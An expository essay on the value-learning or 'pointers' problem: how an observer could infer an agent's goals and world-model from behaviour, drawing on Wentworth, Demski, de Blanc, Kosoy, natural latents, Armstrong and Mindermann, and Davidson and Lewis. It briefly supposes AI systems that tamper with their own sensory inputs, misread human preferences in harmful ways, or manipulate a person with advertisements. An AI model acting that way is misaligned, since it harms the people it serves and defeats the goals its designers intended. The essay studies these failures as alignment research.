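Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, describes this difficulty for an ideal agent that reasons perfectly and maximises expected utility, so human bias isn't the cause. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The agent's utility depends mostly on latent variables, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness.
2. The agent values these things themselves, not its own estimates of them.
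3. Some of the variables may match nothing in the world, or nothing in a better model of it.
4. So even someone who knows the agent's utility function exactly may be unable to say what would satisfy it.

Sharper senses wouldn't make happiness observable, because a forced smile can look just like a real one. Even a list of every atom's position wouldn't be enough, because people care about trees and other people, and someone would still have to say which atoms make up a tree.

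An observer can sometimes test whether an agent values a thing or only its own estimate of it. Suppose Ida thinks there is a 0.6 chance that her brother abroad is happy. Visiting him would raise the chance to 0.8, but the journey has a cost of 0.1. She could also take a free pill that would make her certain he is happy without affecting him at all. If we set the value of what she wants at 1, her options have these expected utilities:

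| | She wants him to be happy | She wants to believe he is happy |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Visit him | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Take the pill | 0.6 | 1 |

Without the pill, she visits him in either case. Turning the pill down and visiting is evidence that she cares about her brother. But the observer has to be sure she knows what the pill does, and she might refuse it because she dislikes being deceived about anything.

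A machine that ignores this distinction could do a lot of harm. Wentworth imagines one that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures. People rank a world with mass graves low only when the pictures include news reports of the graves, because otherwise they don't notice them. The machine concludes that people prefer mass killings to go unreported. Calling this a mistake assumes that there is a fact about the killings that people's estimates can get wrong. That seems obvious for killings, but less obvious for some of the things people value.

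Some of Ida's values may never affect her choices. Let $x$ be everything she can influence and $y$ the happiness of people whom nothing she does will ever reach. If her utility is $u(x)+v(y)$, the expected utility of an act $a$ is

$$E[u(x)\mid a] + E[v(y)].$$

The second term is the same for every act, so it never changes which act is best. Her choices fit a $v$ that rises with these people's welfare, one that doesn't depend on it and one that falls with it. She can choose well without thinking about them, because she only has to compare the things her acts would change. A machine that could affect these people would need $v$, but it couldn't learn $v$ by watching her.

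Other variables in a person's model correspond to nothing in the world. Wentworth's examples include ghosts and perpetual motion machines. The concept of a tree, by contrast, corresponds to a real pattern. We can learn something about other trees by looking at one, and even an alien with a very different model could notice this.

A helper that plans with the person's model will make predictions as bad as theirs, but if it plans with a better model, the things the person values may not appear in it. Asking the person to rank the helper's possible actions doesn't avoid the problem, since they may have no way to think about those actions, just as someone from the Middle Ages could hardly have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

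### Learning that there are no ghosts

Wentworth's main example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. This seems harmless at first, because if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. Demski's 2021 follow-up, also called *The Pointers Problem*, makes the case harder. In the harder version, Nora and almost everyone she knows try to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and then she learns that there are no ghosts. Pleasing them had been her reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives.

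Demski describes three ways she could react. She could drop the explanation but keep the values, and still think lying is wrong. She could drop every value she had explained by ghosts and keep only the others, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing outside ceremonies. Or she could go through her values one by one and ask which she would have come to hold anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted.

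Nothing Nora did before the discovery tells an observer which reaction to expect. Let $g$ be her probability that there are ghosts, and let $u_G(a)$ and $u_N(a)$ be how much she values act $a$ with and without them. She chooses the act with the highest

$$g\,u_G(a) + (1-g)\,u_N(a).$$

If she is certain that ghosts exist, $g$ is 1 and the second term disappears, so her choices put no limits on $u_N$. If she has a little doubt, they put only a weak limit on it. Suppose $g$ is 0.99 and honesty is better than lying by 1 if there are ghosts. As long as she is honest, the observer can conclude only that, if there are no ghosts, lying is better by at most 99.

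Demski thinks this would be manageable if Nora already had settled views about a world without ghosts and a helper could infer them. It is harder if she has no such views, or doesn't trust the ones she would form in the shock of the discovery. An observer can wait to see how she reacts, but her first reaction is poor evidence of what she values if she would want to think for years, with help, before deciding how to live.

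Most people's values probably don't depend so heavily on a single belief. Nora presumably loves her family, whatever reasons she gives for not murdering them. This is a good reason to expect most of her behaviour to survive if she stops believing in ghosts, but having several motives for the same act also makes her values harder for an observer to infer. She may have lit incense for the ghosts, to fit in with her neighbours or because she liked the smell, and she may not know herself how much each of these mattered.

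### When the hidden cause is a useful fiction

Ghosts are an extreme case, but some variables psychologists use every day raise a similar question. Demski's example is depression. We talk about it as if it were a hidden condition that causes poor sleep, low mood and loss of appetite. Many psychologists think instead that these problems cause and reinforce one another, with no separate condition behind them.

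The statistician Brian Everitt, quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), criticises researchers who name a latent variable and then treat it as a real thing that they only need to measure. He thinks such a variable never contains more than the observed variables and the model's assumptions. But someone who reasons with a hidden cause treats it as a further fact, which could in principle differ while all the symptoms stayed the same, so they can care about the cause itself.

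This can mislead an observer about what a patient wants. Suppose Paul is depressed and thinks that his poor sleep is only a symptom. A doctor offers a sleep treatment that, according to the network theory, would break the cycle and relieve his other symptoms. Paul refuses it because he expects it to hide the real problem. An observer who accepts the network theory and assumes that Paul does too will conclude that he doesn't much want to get well.

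Suppose a machine's model captures all the links between the symptoms but has no variable for depression. The machine shouldn't try to convince Paul that he is cured, and it shouldn't plan with his cruder model. Wentworth suggests translating Paul's values into the machine's model as faithfully as possible. Demski objects that there may be no good translation, and that Paul has no particular reason to want the best available one if it is bad. Demski would rather the machine use models that are, by Paul's own standards, good at tracking what he cares about. Paul can believe that a psychiatrist judges depression better than he does, and could come to believe the same of a machine.

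Under this proposal, an observer can also look at whom people trust, which they show by whom they consult and whether they change their plans afterwards. If Paul accepts the sleep treatment once a psychiatrist recommends it, he probably wanted to get well all along. But he may be deferring out of politeness, and trust can be misplaced.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

An agent that improves its own model faces the same problem without a helper. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers a machine whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine understands temperature in terms of how atoms move. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly distinct objects, and it needs a new way to define its goal. People can face similar crises, and the LessWrong entry *ontological crisis* gives the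 example of a believer who loses faith in God.

Designers could give the machine goals about its own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its model changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what a machine does to the world. An input is only a sign of that, and the machine might learn to tamper with it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) instead proposes that designers describe the structures that matter and the machine look for them in the model it learns. If it finds no match, it may fail, or it may keep learning in case a later model contains one.

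De Blanc tries to use the two models to calculate one mapping from the new states to the old ones and another in the opposite direction. If we translate a state into the other model, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back, we should get about the same prediction as if we had stayed in the first model. The two models should also give matching predictions of what the agent will see.

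De Blanc tests this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It thinks the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that there are five. The mapping can divide a new cell between several old ones, and the new cell's utility is then the weighted average of theirs. The table shows de Blanc's result, and a last column that adds a different goal for comparison:

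| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | second or third, about half each | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 |

This seems correct for an agent that wanted to reach the right end. The right end looks the same as before, so there is little doubt about which new cell matches it. De Blanc mentions a slightly less plausible alternative, the fourth cell, because it is three steps from the left end, as the right end used to be.

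It is much less clear what an agent that wanted the third cell should do. That cell was next to the right end and two steps from the left end. In the longer corridor, the fourth cell is next to the right end and the third is two steps from the left. De Blanc's method assigns the fourth cell twice the value of the third. But the new model predicts the same experiences whatever mapping we choose, so nothing the agent learns about the corridor could show that this answer is wrong. The choice is therefore arbitrary unless something else about the agent's goal settles it.

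The program started from random mappings and found several that no small change would improve, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. Weighting errors about movement differently relative to errors about what the agent sees could change which mapping comes out best. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and offers it as a first attempt.

An observer who had watched the agent stand in the third cell for years would not know whether it wanted to be near the right end or away from the left. The agent's first move after discovering the fifth cell would show how it extended its goal, but perhaps it had never preferred one description to the other and chose between them only then.

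### Utilities without complete descriptions of the world

Demski thinks part of the trouble comes from assuming that a rational agent has a utility for every complete physical state of the universe, a view he argues against in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). On that view, an agent that values happiness needs a utility function that can compute happiness from the positions of particles, but people valued happiness long before they knew that particles existed.

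Demski prefers Jeffrey's framework, in which a proposition such as "my brother is happy" can have a desirability even if the agent has no idea what happiness consists of physically. The framework does not require complete descriptions of the world to exist.

This also helps with goals that no finite calculation could check. Suppose pressing a button on any day is worth 10 and never pressing it is worth −10. If no one has pressed it yet, no program can calculate the utility from the history so far, because someone might still press it. But an agent can calculate an expected utility from its probabilities. Suppose it gives a probability of one half to never pressing, a quarter to pressing on the first day, an eighth to the second day and so on. The expected utility is 0 at the start, −3.3 after one day without a press and −6 after two. An observer has a harder problem than the agent, because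 someone who wants to press the button eventually but keeps putting it off behaves just like someone who doesn't care about it.

In a review of the essay, the AI theorist Vanessa Kosoy agrees that tying goals to physics is a mistake, but thinks Jeffrey's framework offers at best a hint of a solution, because it doesn't explain what language the propositions are in or how their desirabilities should change as the agent learns. Kosoy also doubts that we need goals that no program can evaluate, and points out that the probabilities can be just as hard to calculate. For example, if the button gets pressed on the day a randomly chosen program finishes running, no program can calculate the chance that the button ever gets pressed.

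Kosoy would keep ordinary utility functions but attach them to a coarse description of the world. The agent might care only about whether people are happy. When it learns about nerve cells, it gets a better account of what makes people happy, and its goal doesn't change. Each detailed theory it considers comes with a rule $m$ that says which coarse state a detailed state $s'$ belongs to. The utility of $s'$ is then simply

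$$u'(s') = u(m(s')).$$

De Blanc uses the same formula, with averages where a state has several matches, but has to derive the rule by comparing two finished models. For Kosoy's agent, the rule is part of every theory it can consider. Kosoy's approach works well if the coarse description contains everything the agent cares about. If the corridor agent's description had only two states, "at the right end" and "elsewhere", a fifth cell would have caused no difficulty.

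The drawback is that the coarse description can never change. If Nora's description has no state without ghosts, she has to interpret everything she learns as a fact about ghosts. If it does have such a state, she must already assign it a utility, which is the manageable version of Demski's case. Demski replied to Kosoy that people move between several descriptions, such as those of an economist and a hippie, and may have to do philosophical work to reconcile the values in them. Kosoy thinks we should treat this as human preferences changing over time, and that no mathematical principle of rationality determines how they should change.

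Kosoy's proposal seems better for building a machine, and Demski's seems to describe people more accurately. Neither gives an observer any new evidence. To use Kosoy's, the observer would have to infer the coarse description and all the rules that connect it to more detailed theories. To use Demski's, the observer would have to know which propositions the agent considers and what it means by them.

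### Variables that two models must share

Some latent variables may be so useful for prediction that any good model has to contain them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes two agents who give the same odds on everything they can observe, so their bets don't reveal that one explains a set of numbers as rolls of a biased die and the other uses a complicated neural network. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one agent can still be sure that its latent variable has a counterpart in the other's model.

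Let's call the agents Kim and Leo. They must agree on the probabilities of two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent's latent variable must fully explain how $X_1$ and $X_2$ are connected, so that once we know its value, learning $X_1$ gives us no more information about $X_2$. Kim's variable is a natural latent if we can also work out its value from $X_1$ alone and from $X_2$ alone. For example, two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, and we can measure it in either part. Once we know it, learning about the molecules in one part gives us practically no more information about those in the other.

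If Kim's variable $T$ is natural, Leo's variable must determine it. Once we know the value of Leo's variable, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent. But $T$ is a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, so $T$ is then independent of itself. That is possible only if $T$ has just one possible value for each value of Leo's variable.

Natural latents are also the only variables with this guarantee. For example, suppose a coin has a 0.8 or a 0.2 chance of landing heads, both equally likely, and someone tosses it twice. Kim's latent variable is the coin's bias. Leo thinks the first toss is fair and the second will match it with probability 0.68. They make the same predictions, with a probability of 0.34 for two heads, 0.34 for two tails and 0.16 for each mixed result. But Leo's explanation uses only the first toss, which doesn't determine the bias, because a first toss of heads still leaves a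 20% chance that the coin favours tails. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ were batches of 1,000 tosses each, either batch would almost certainly reveal the bias, and Leo couldn't explain the connection between them without information that determines it.

Real cases are usually approximate like this, and the theorem allows for small errors. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, and ask whether heads or tails is more common in the first 1,000 tosses. Someone who has seen only the second 1,000 tosses has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, compared with one bit for a fair toss. The theorem guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

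Earlier work used stochastic natural latents, a looser kind that is easier to find in data but gives a weaker guarantee. In August 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* announced a proof that wherever the looser kind exists, the stricter kind does too, at least approximately. That proof had a fatal flaw, as the online version of *Natural Latents* acknowledges, but a new proof followed in August 2026. Researchers who find the looser kind in data therefore know that there is a stricter one to look for.

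The theorem is especially attractive to an observer because it doesn't require access to the inside of the agent's model. If two parts of the world share a natural latent, the observer can conclude that the agent's model contains it in some form. This conclusion requires the agent and the observer to make the same predictions about those two parts, which is a limited version of rational expectations. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024) warns that even small differences in prediction can sometimes make the conclusion badly wrong. Two agents could in principle settle such differences by experiment, but an observer who can only watch may not notice them.

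A shared variable may also be a poor guide to what the agent wants. Suppose Nora thinks that everyone in a house falls ill when the ghosts are angry, while a doctor thinks they fall ill when the well is contaminated. Both expect the same pattern of illness, in which any one person's symptoms reveal the hidden cause and nothing else connects the symptoms of different people. Then "the ghosts are angry" and "the well is contaminated" are both natural latents, and each determines the other. The best translation of Nora's wish to calm the ghosts is a wish to clean the well. Cleaning the well helps if she wants her family to be healthy, but if she wants her ancestors to be at peace, it gives her nothing she wanted, even if everyone recovers and she believes that the ghosts are content.

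Of all these ideas, natural latents probably help most when the observer can see only behaviour, because they suggest what an agent's goals could be about. Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of agent to track these variables, since they carry only the information that connects different parts of the world. It is less clear how many human values they cover. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the work on natural latents for having too few precisely worked examples. Friendship might qualify, since two people's letters and their behaviour at a funeral can each show that they are friends, but neither is likely to show it as reliably as 1,000 tosses show a coin's bias.

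To find out whether the agent cares about one of these variables, the observer has to see a choice in which the variable no longer matches its usual signs, as when Ida could take the pill. The observer could offer Nora a choice between a ceremony that she believes calms the ghosts without curing anyone and a medicine that she believes cures people but leaves the ghosts angry.

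## What could make one explanation the correct one

An observer would learn something new about what Nora wants from her choice between the ceremony and the medicine. The observer can't learn more about Dana's beliefs from her choices, because the two explanations of those choices predict the same response to every ticket anyone could offer her. An observer who prefers one explanation needs a reason other than how well it fits. The observer might pick the simpler one, or the one that makes Dana more reasonable, or try to find out what happens in her brain when she chooses.

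### The shortest explanation

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether simplicity is enough to work out what a person wants. They assume the observer knows the true transition probabilities and the person's complete policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. This is more than behaviour could ever provide in practice. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. The planner includes any biases and false beliefs, so the observer must also infer the person's world-model.

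Take Gita, who plays chess fairly well but sometimes overlooks a threat. At least five explanations predict exactly the same moves:

| What Gita wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| to win | sensibly, with some lapses |
| to lose | perversely, choosing what a sensible planner would choose in order to win |
| nothing | she makes these moves whatever she wants |
| to make exactly the moves she makes | greedily, doing what she wants most at that moment |
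| to avoid exactly the moves she makes | perversely, doing what she wants least at that moment |

Most of us would accept only the first. Armstrong and Mindermann call the last three degenerate, and prove that they are nearly as short as any explanation could be. They measure the complexity $K$ of something by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Let $\pi$ be Gita's policy, and let $(p,R)$ be any planner and reward function that explain it. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, which takes only a few more instructions, so

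$$K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + a$$

for some small number $a$. A few instructions are also enough to turn the policy into the greedy explanation. The reward function is the kind Shah used, with 1 for the move the policy makes and 0 for any other, and the planner takes the move with the highest immediate reward. If these instructions have length $b$, then

$$K(\text{greedy explanation}) \le K(\pi) + b \le K(p,R) + a + b.$$

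Therefore, no explanation can be more than $a+b$ bits shorter than the greedy one. If the shortest possible explanation of Gita's play were 1,000,000 bits long and $a+b$ were 100, the greedy explanation would be at most 1,000,100 bits long. The same argument applies to the other two degenerate explanations. Turning "wants to win" into "wants to lose" takes only two minus signs, one in the reward function and one in the planner.

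Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much. If we also count running time, the explanation in which Gita wants nothing is as fast as any, because it just produces her moves. Limiting only the planner's length allows the greedy explanation, and limiting only the reward function's length allows the one in which she wants nothing. If we require the planner and the reward function to be about equally long, we can use the greedy explanation for some positions and the other for the rest.

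#### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that a degenerate explanation may be the shortest, but not that it is shorter than the sensible one. A simplicity prior usually halves an explanation's weight for every extra bit, so if the sensible explanation of Gita's play were the shortest and the greedy one were 100 bits longer, the observer would favour the sensible one by $2^{100}$ to 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations of people are much longer than the minimum, partly because human biases are so detailed. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person and each product, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify that this effect is a bias, while paying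 more for better-tasting chocolate is not. The degenerate explanations don't have to include either classification.

Critics have replied that a long explanation may still be the shortest one available. They compare the argument to one in physics, where we could put the entire history of the universe into its initial conditions and add laws that do nothing, or start with a void and add a law that lists everything that happens. Few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature. The critics are right that the conjecture needs more support. If Gita's brain has separate parts for predicting what a move will lead to and for judging whether that is good, a short program for her moves would probably have them too. But then the case for the sensible explanation depends on how her brain works, which we can't assume.

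This reply doesn't help with the explanation in which Gita wants to lose. That explanation differs from the sensible one by only a few bits, and which is shorter depends on the programming language. In a language whose basic command finds the worst option instead of the best, the perverse planner could be shorter. A machine that used this explanation to help Gita would help her lose.

### Simple goals that predict new behaviour

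Demski accepts that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that simplicity can still make utility theory informative. Demski expects that when people are in unusual situations and have time to think, assuming they have simple goals and a simple world-model will predict their behaviour better than assuming they follow a simple policy. Suppose Felix moves to a cabin with a wood stove and no button. An observer who thinks that Felix wants warmth and that he knows what stoves do would expect him to light the stove, while an observer who has recorded only that he presses the button every morning would have no basis for a prediction.

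Demski expects simple utility functions to explain the behaviour of very capable agents, but concedes that the usual coherence arguments don't show this. Ngo objected that many people live by rules such as never lying, which are simple to state but very complicated to express as utility functions. Demski agreed that a policy describes such people better than a utility function does, and would use both kinds of description.

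Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't refute Demski, because their observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and has nothing left to predict. An observer who has seen only part of Felix's behaviour can test whether a goal or a habit explains it better by waiting to see what he does in a new situation. But this test can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in every situation. If Felix wanted to be cold but planned perversely, he would still light the stove. Demski's approach rules out this explanation by having the observer assume, independently of the data, that agents plan well.

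A simplicity prior may also favour the wrong explanation of Dana's choices. Like Savage's method, it would favour the first explanation, in which money is worth the same to her whether she is sick or well, because that explanation needs one number fewer than the second. But being sick really might make her short of money.

Some researchers first ask whether a system has goals at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) studies how far we can see a system as pursuing a goal. It describes related work by Orseau and colleagues, inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and goals in order to predict it. They combined a simplicity prior over utility functions with a model of an agent that sometimes acts at random.

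### Goals that are easy to state and hard to achieve

Kosoy disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion directly. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of a research programme on the mathematics of agents, proposes judging a goal by how hard it is to achieve compared with how hard it is to state. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the score is

$$\min_{\pi'} K(\pi') - K(U),$$

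where the minimum runs over all policies $\pi'$ that achieve at least as much expected utility as $\pi$. The observer looks for the utility function with the highest score.

Here is how this might work for Gita, with invented numbers. We count only programs that need no more computing time than she does.

| Possible goal | Bits needed to state it | Shortest program that does as well as Gita | Score |
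|---|---|---|---|
| win | 1,000 | 50,000 | 49,000 |
| lose | 1,000 | 200 | −800 |
| make exactly her moves | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | about 0 |

A program can easily lose as often as Gita does by resigning at once. Making exactly her moves is hard, but stating that goal takes as long as describing her whole policy. Of the three goals, only winning has a short description and explains a lot of skill.

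This excludes all the degenerate explanations by assuming that agents are good at pursuing their goals, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who say that the observer has to assume something about the planner. Kosoy's assumption is at least general and doesn't depend on human psychology, but it can still fail. For example, a grandmaster who wants to let a child win, but can't bear to make a bad move, would get a high score for wanting to win.

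The formula also ignores computing time, which the table limits. A program that searches every possible continuation of a chess game is short and plays perfectly, though it would never finish in practice. If we count only length, this program does at least as well as Gita, so the score for winning drops to almost nothing. A commenter raised this problem in general terms, and Kosoy agreed that the formula is a toy version and that a realistic one has to include how much computation a program uses.

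Even a perfect agent's policy doesn't fully determine its utility function. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must agree near every possible history, apart from their zero point and unit. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* now notes that the conjecture is false as stated. If an agent never takes a certain action, we can lower the utility of everything that would follow it without changing what the agent does. Other versions of the conjecture may still be true. Kosoy doesn't expect a single natural answer for systems that show little skill, such as a rock.

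For our purposes, the main limitation concerns beliefs. The formula above takes the agent's starting probabilities as given. Kosoy has a more general version that infers them together with the utility function and subtracts the length of both. But Dana's two explanations rank all possible policies in the same order, so the same programs do as well as she does under either. The scores differ only by the number of bits needed to state her beliefs and utilities. Kosoy's approach therefore gives us a reason to reject perverse planners, but it can only use simplicity to choose between explanations that exchange probabilities and utilities.

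*Finding Goals in the World Model* makes a related proposal that draws on Kosoy's ideas, but the details of its weighting can favour a contrived goal over a natural one. It weights each utility function by its simplicity and by how rarely a random policy would do as well as the agent. Suppose an agent makes 100 yes-or-no decisions by a rule that takes 60 bits to state. If we choose random policies by tossing a fair coin for each decision, only one in $2^{100}$ matches the agent exactly. The contrived goal of making exactly those decisions then gets a weight of $2^{-60} \times 2^{100} = 2^{40}$. A natural goal that takes 20 bits to state, and that one random policy in $2^{50}$ achieves as well as the agent does, gets $2^{-20} \times 2^{50} = 2^{30}$.

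We can avoid this by assigning higher probability to policies with short programs. The chance of an exact match is then about $2^{-60}$, and the contrived goal's weight falls to about 1. The proposal does not establish which prior over utility functions is best, or how an observer would know that a prior leads to a good approximation of what a person wants.

### Charity

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* admits that Armstrong and Mindermann's result can seem of little practical interest, because people usually find it obvious what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they say nobody could learn from observation alone. Philosophers have studied such assumptions under the name of charity.

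#### Interpreting someone whose language we don't know

The philosopher Donald Davidson, who ran experiments on Ramsey's method in the 1950s, noticed that such experiments assume the subject and the experimenter understand the offers in the same way. He therefore considered an interpreter who has to work out a speaker's language as well as their beliefs and desires. The interpreter starts only with evidence of whether the speaker would rather one sentence were true than another, and doesn't have to know what either sentence means.

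Jeffrey's theory suits this task because it assigns both a probability and a desirability to the same things. Davidson applies it to sentences instead of propositions, in three steps.

The interpreter first looks for logical words. By Jeffrey's averaging rule, a sentence and its negation can't both be more desirable than a certainty. So if the speaker ranks some sentences above a certainty, and adding a particular word to them always produces sentences ranked below it, that word may mean "not". Davidson uses a connective that means "not both", from which logicians can define all the others.

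Next come the numbers. If we set the desirability of a certainty at 0, the same rule gives a sentence $s$ the probability

$$P(s) = \frac{-D(\text{not } s)}{D(s) - D(\text{not } s)}.$$

If $s$ has a desirability of 3 and its negation has −1, the speaker's probability for $s$ is $1/(3+1) = 0.25$. The interpreter now knows how likely the speaker thinks $s$ is to be true, but not what $s$ is about.

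To find that out, the interpreter watches what changes the probability. If the probability jumps whenever it starts raining nearby, the sentence probably means that it is raining. This assumes that the speaker is usually right about the weather. Davidson thought this kind of charity was unavoidable, because someone who was wrong about nearly everything to do with rain wouldn't have beliefs about rain at all.

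Charity is a milder assumption than rational expectations, because the speaker has to be right about most things but may be wrong about any particular one, such as whether an umbrella leaks. Charity can also reduce the freedom that Bolker found in Jeffrey's theory. If the ranking fits either a speaker who thinks a good harvest is 50% likely or an optimist who thinks it is 75% likely, the interpreter can prefer the one whose probabilities better match the harvests the speaker has seen.

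#### What a reasonable person would believe and want

David Lewis considered a similar problem in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asks how these facts determine what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Two of Lewis's constraints are especially relevant to an observer. Karl's beliefs and desires should make his behaviour reasonable, and they should be the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. If we would have made a mistake after seeing what Karl has seen, we should expect him to make it too.

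Gita's case requires both constraints. The first excludes the explanation that she wants to lose, because her moves would then be unreasonable. The explanation that she wants to make exactly the moves she makes satisfies the first constraint, since her moves would then be perfectly reasonable. The second constraint excludes it, because nothing in an ordinary life would lead someone to want that particular list of moves.

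Lewis's approach also changes what the observer should look for. To decide whether Felix enjoys pressing a dead button or thinks it works, we should find out what he has seen and heard about it. If the landlord told him it controls the heater, he probably believes it does. For Dana, we might ask whether her doctor has warned her about her health and whether she has savings. If her evidence suggests a 50% chance of sickness and she would lose her wages, the second explanation is better. If she has savings and several relatives with the same illness, the first may be better.

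Sometimes both explanations will be equally reasonable. Lewis doubted that two quite different interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly. He said that if someone proved they could, this would only show that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. His view seems too hopeful for precise probabilities, since a reasonable person in Dana's position could easily think the chance was 50% or 60%.

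#### Whose standards the observer uses

Charity requires a standard of what is reasonable, and people don't entirely agree on one. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about which answer to Allais's problem was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An observer's choice of explanation will therefore partly reflect their background.

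The problem is harder when someone has influenced the agent. Suppose a machine shows a man manipulative advertisements and he buys the product. His policy includes how he acts after seeing such advertisements, so his behaviour fits both the explanation that he wants the product and the explanation that the advertisements overrode his judgement. Most people would accept the second explanation if the machine had used drugs or brain surgery, but that is a judgement about what counts as interference. *Other versions of no free lunch in value learning* similarly holds that no simple definition separates a bias from a preference without relying on human judgement.

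*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* traces our agreement about one another's preferences to a shared human capacity for empathy. According to the essay, an artificial system without this capacity could predict human behaviour perfectly, conclude that people are fully rational, and "would not be wrong". That claim is too strong if Gita has any beliefs and goals beyond what her moves show, because a machine that thinks she meant to lose her queen is then wrong about her. But the essay does give a good reason for caution in applying charity to unfamiliar agents, since we have some idea of what a person with Karl's upbringing ought to want, but much less of what a bacterium or an AI system ought to want.

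### Whether beliefs are more than a summary of choices

Many economists who follow Savage would say that there is nothing more to find out about Dana, because probabilities and utilities only summarise her preferences. Lara Buchak calls this view formalism, and Wedgwood contrasts it with "psychological realism" in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*. Realists hold that the strength of a preference is a fact about the agent's mind, and that a representation theorem only gives us a way to measure it.

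The two views disagree about agents that don't satisfy all of a theorem's axioms. Omar ranked only four ways of investing, and wide ranges of probabilities and utilities fit that ranking. A formalist has to say that Omar has no unique utilities. As Wedgwood points out, a realist can say that he does have them, even though the theorem doesn't identify them.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman has argued that economists can't define preferences by choices, because choices also depend on beliefs. Romeo, for example, kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. He doesn't prefer death to a life with Juliet, although he could have had that life by waiting for her to wake up.

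In a 2021 defence of revealed preference theory, Johanna Thoma replies that such cases require only a limited concession. The economist must describe the options as Romeo sees them, and Romeo's choice then reveals that he prefers death to life without Juliet. Preferences can still be nothing more than patterns of choice between options described this way.

This is a good defence of a method in economics, but it doesn't help an observer find an agent's unknown world-model. To describe Romeo's options, we already have to know what he thinks has happened to Juliet. A formalist can accept that there is a fact about what Romeo thinks without accepting that he has exact probabilities in his head. It would be harder to explain why Romeo's belief that Juliet is dead is real, while Dana's belief that she herself is more likely than not to be sick is only a summary of her choices.

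The theorems don't settle the matter for realists either. In 2000 Lyle Zynda described an agent whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1. If the usual probability is $p$, this agent has a degree of belief of $b = 9p+1$, and values an act by

$$\sum_s b(s)\,u(s) - \sum_s u(s).$$

This is always nine times the ordinary expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. On Dana's first explanation, her degree of belief would be 7.75 for sickness and 3.25 for health. A $100 ticket on sickness would be worth $775 - 100 = 675$ to her, and a $300 ticket on health $975 - 300 = 675$, so she would be indifferent between them, as before. The theorem shows that we can describe her with probabilities, but not that her mind uses them.

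Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued more broadly in 2011 that we can't use representation theorems to determine what degrees of belief and utilities are. People often violate the axioms, and it would be strange to conclude that someone who makes Allais's choices has no degrees of belief. To know whether beliefs and utilities are real states that produce choices, we need evidence about how agents work.

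### What to look for inside an agent

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of a choice with two explanations that differ in what happens inside the agent. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one unlikely pair of cards could beat. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice stays in the hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

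If Alice were a computer program, we could read her code to see which explanation is correct. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and stays in if that chance is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and stays in if it is below one half. The two versions have different beliefs about the same hand as well as opposite goals. In practice, we could also tell them apart by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards.

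Reading the program helps only if its labels are accurate. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and brains have no labels. An observer has to work out what each part represents from its causes and effects.

Suppose a scientist finds activity in Dana's brain that rises with the price she would pay for a ticket that pays out if she is sick. The activity could represent her probability of being sick, the value of money to her when she is sick, or the product of the two. A medical test result should change the probability but not the value of money when she is sick, while her employer's promise of sick pay should do the reverse.

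The activity must also drive her choices. If it represents her probability of sickness, then raising it artificially should make her bet more on sickness, whatever the prize, and make her readier to cancel next month's holiday. If it only makes her pay more for the ticket, the scientist may have found something that affects only buying tickets.

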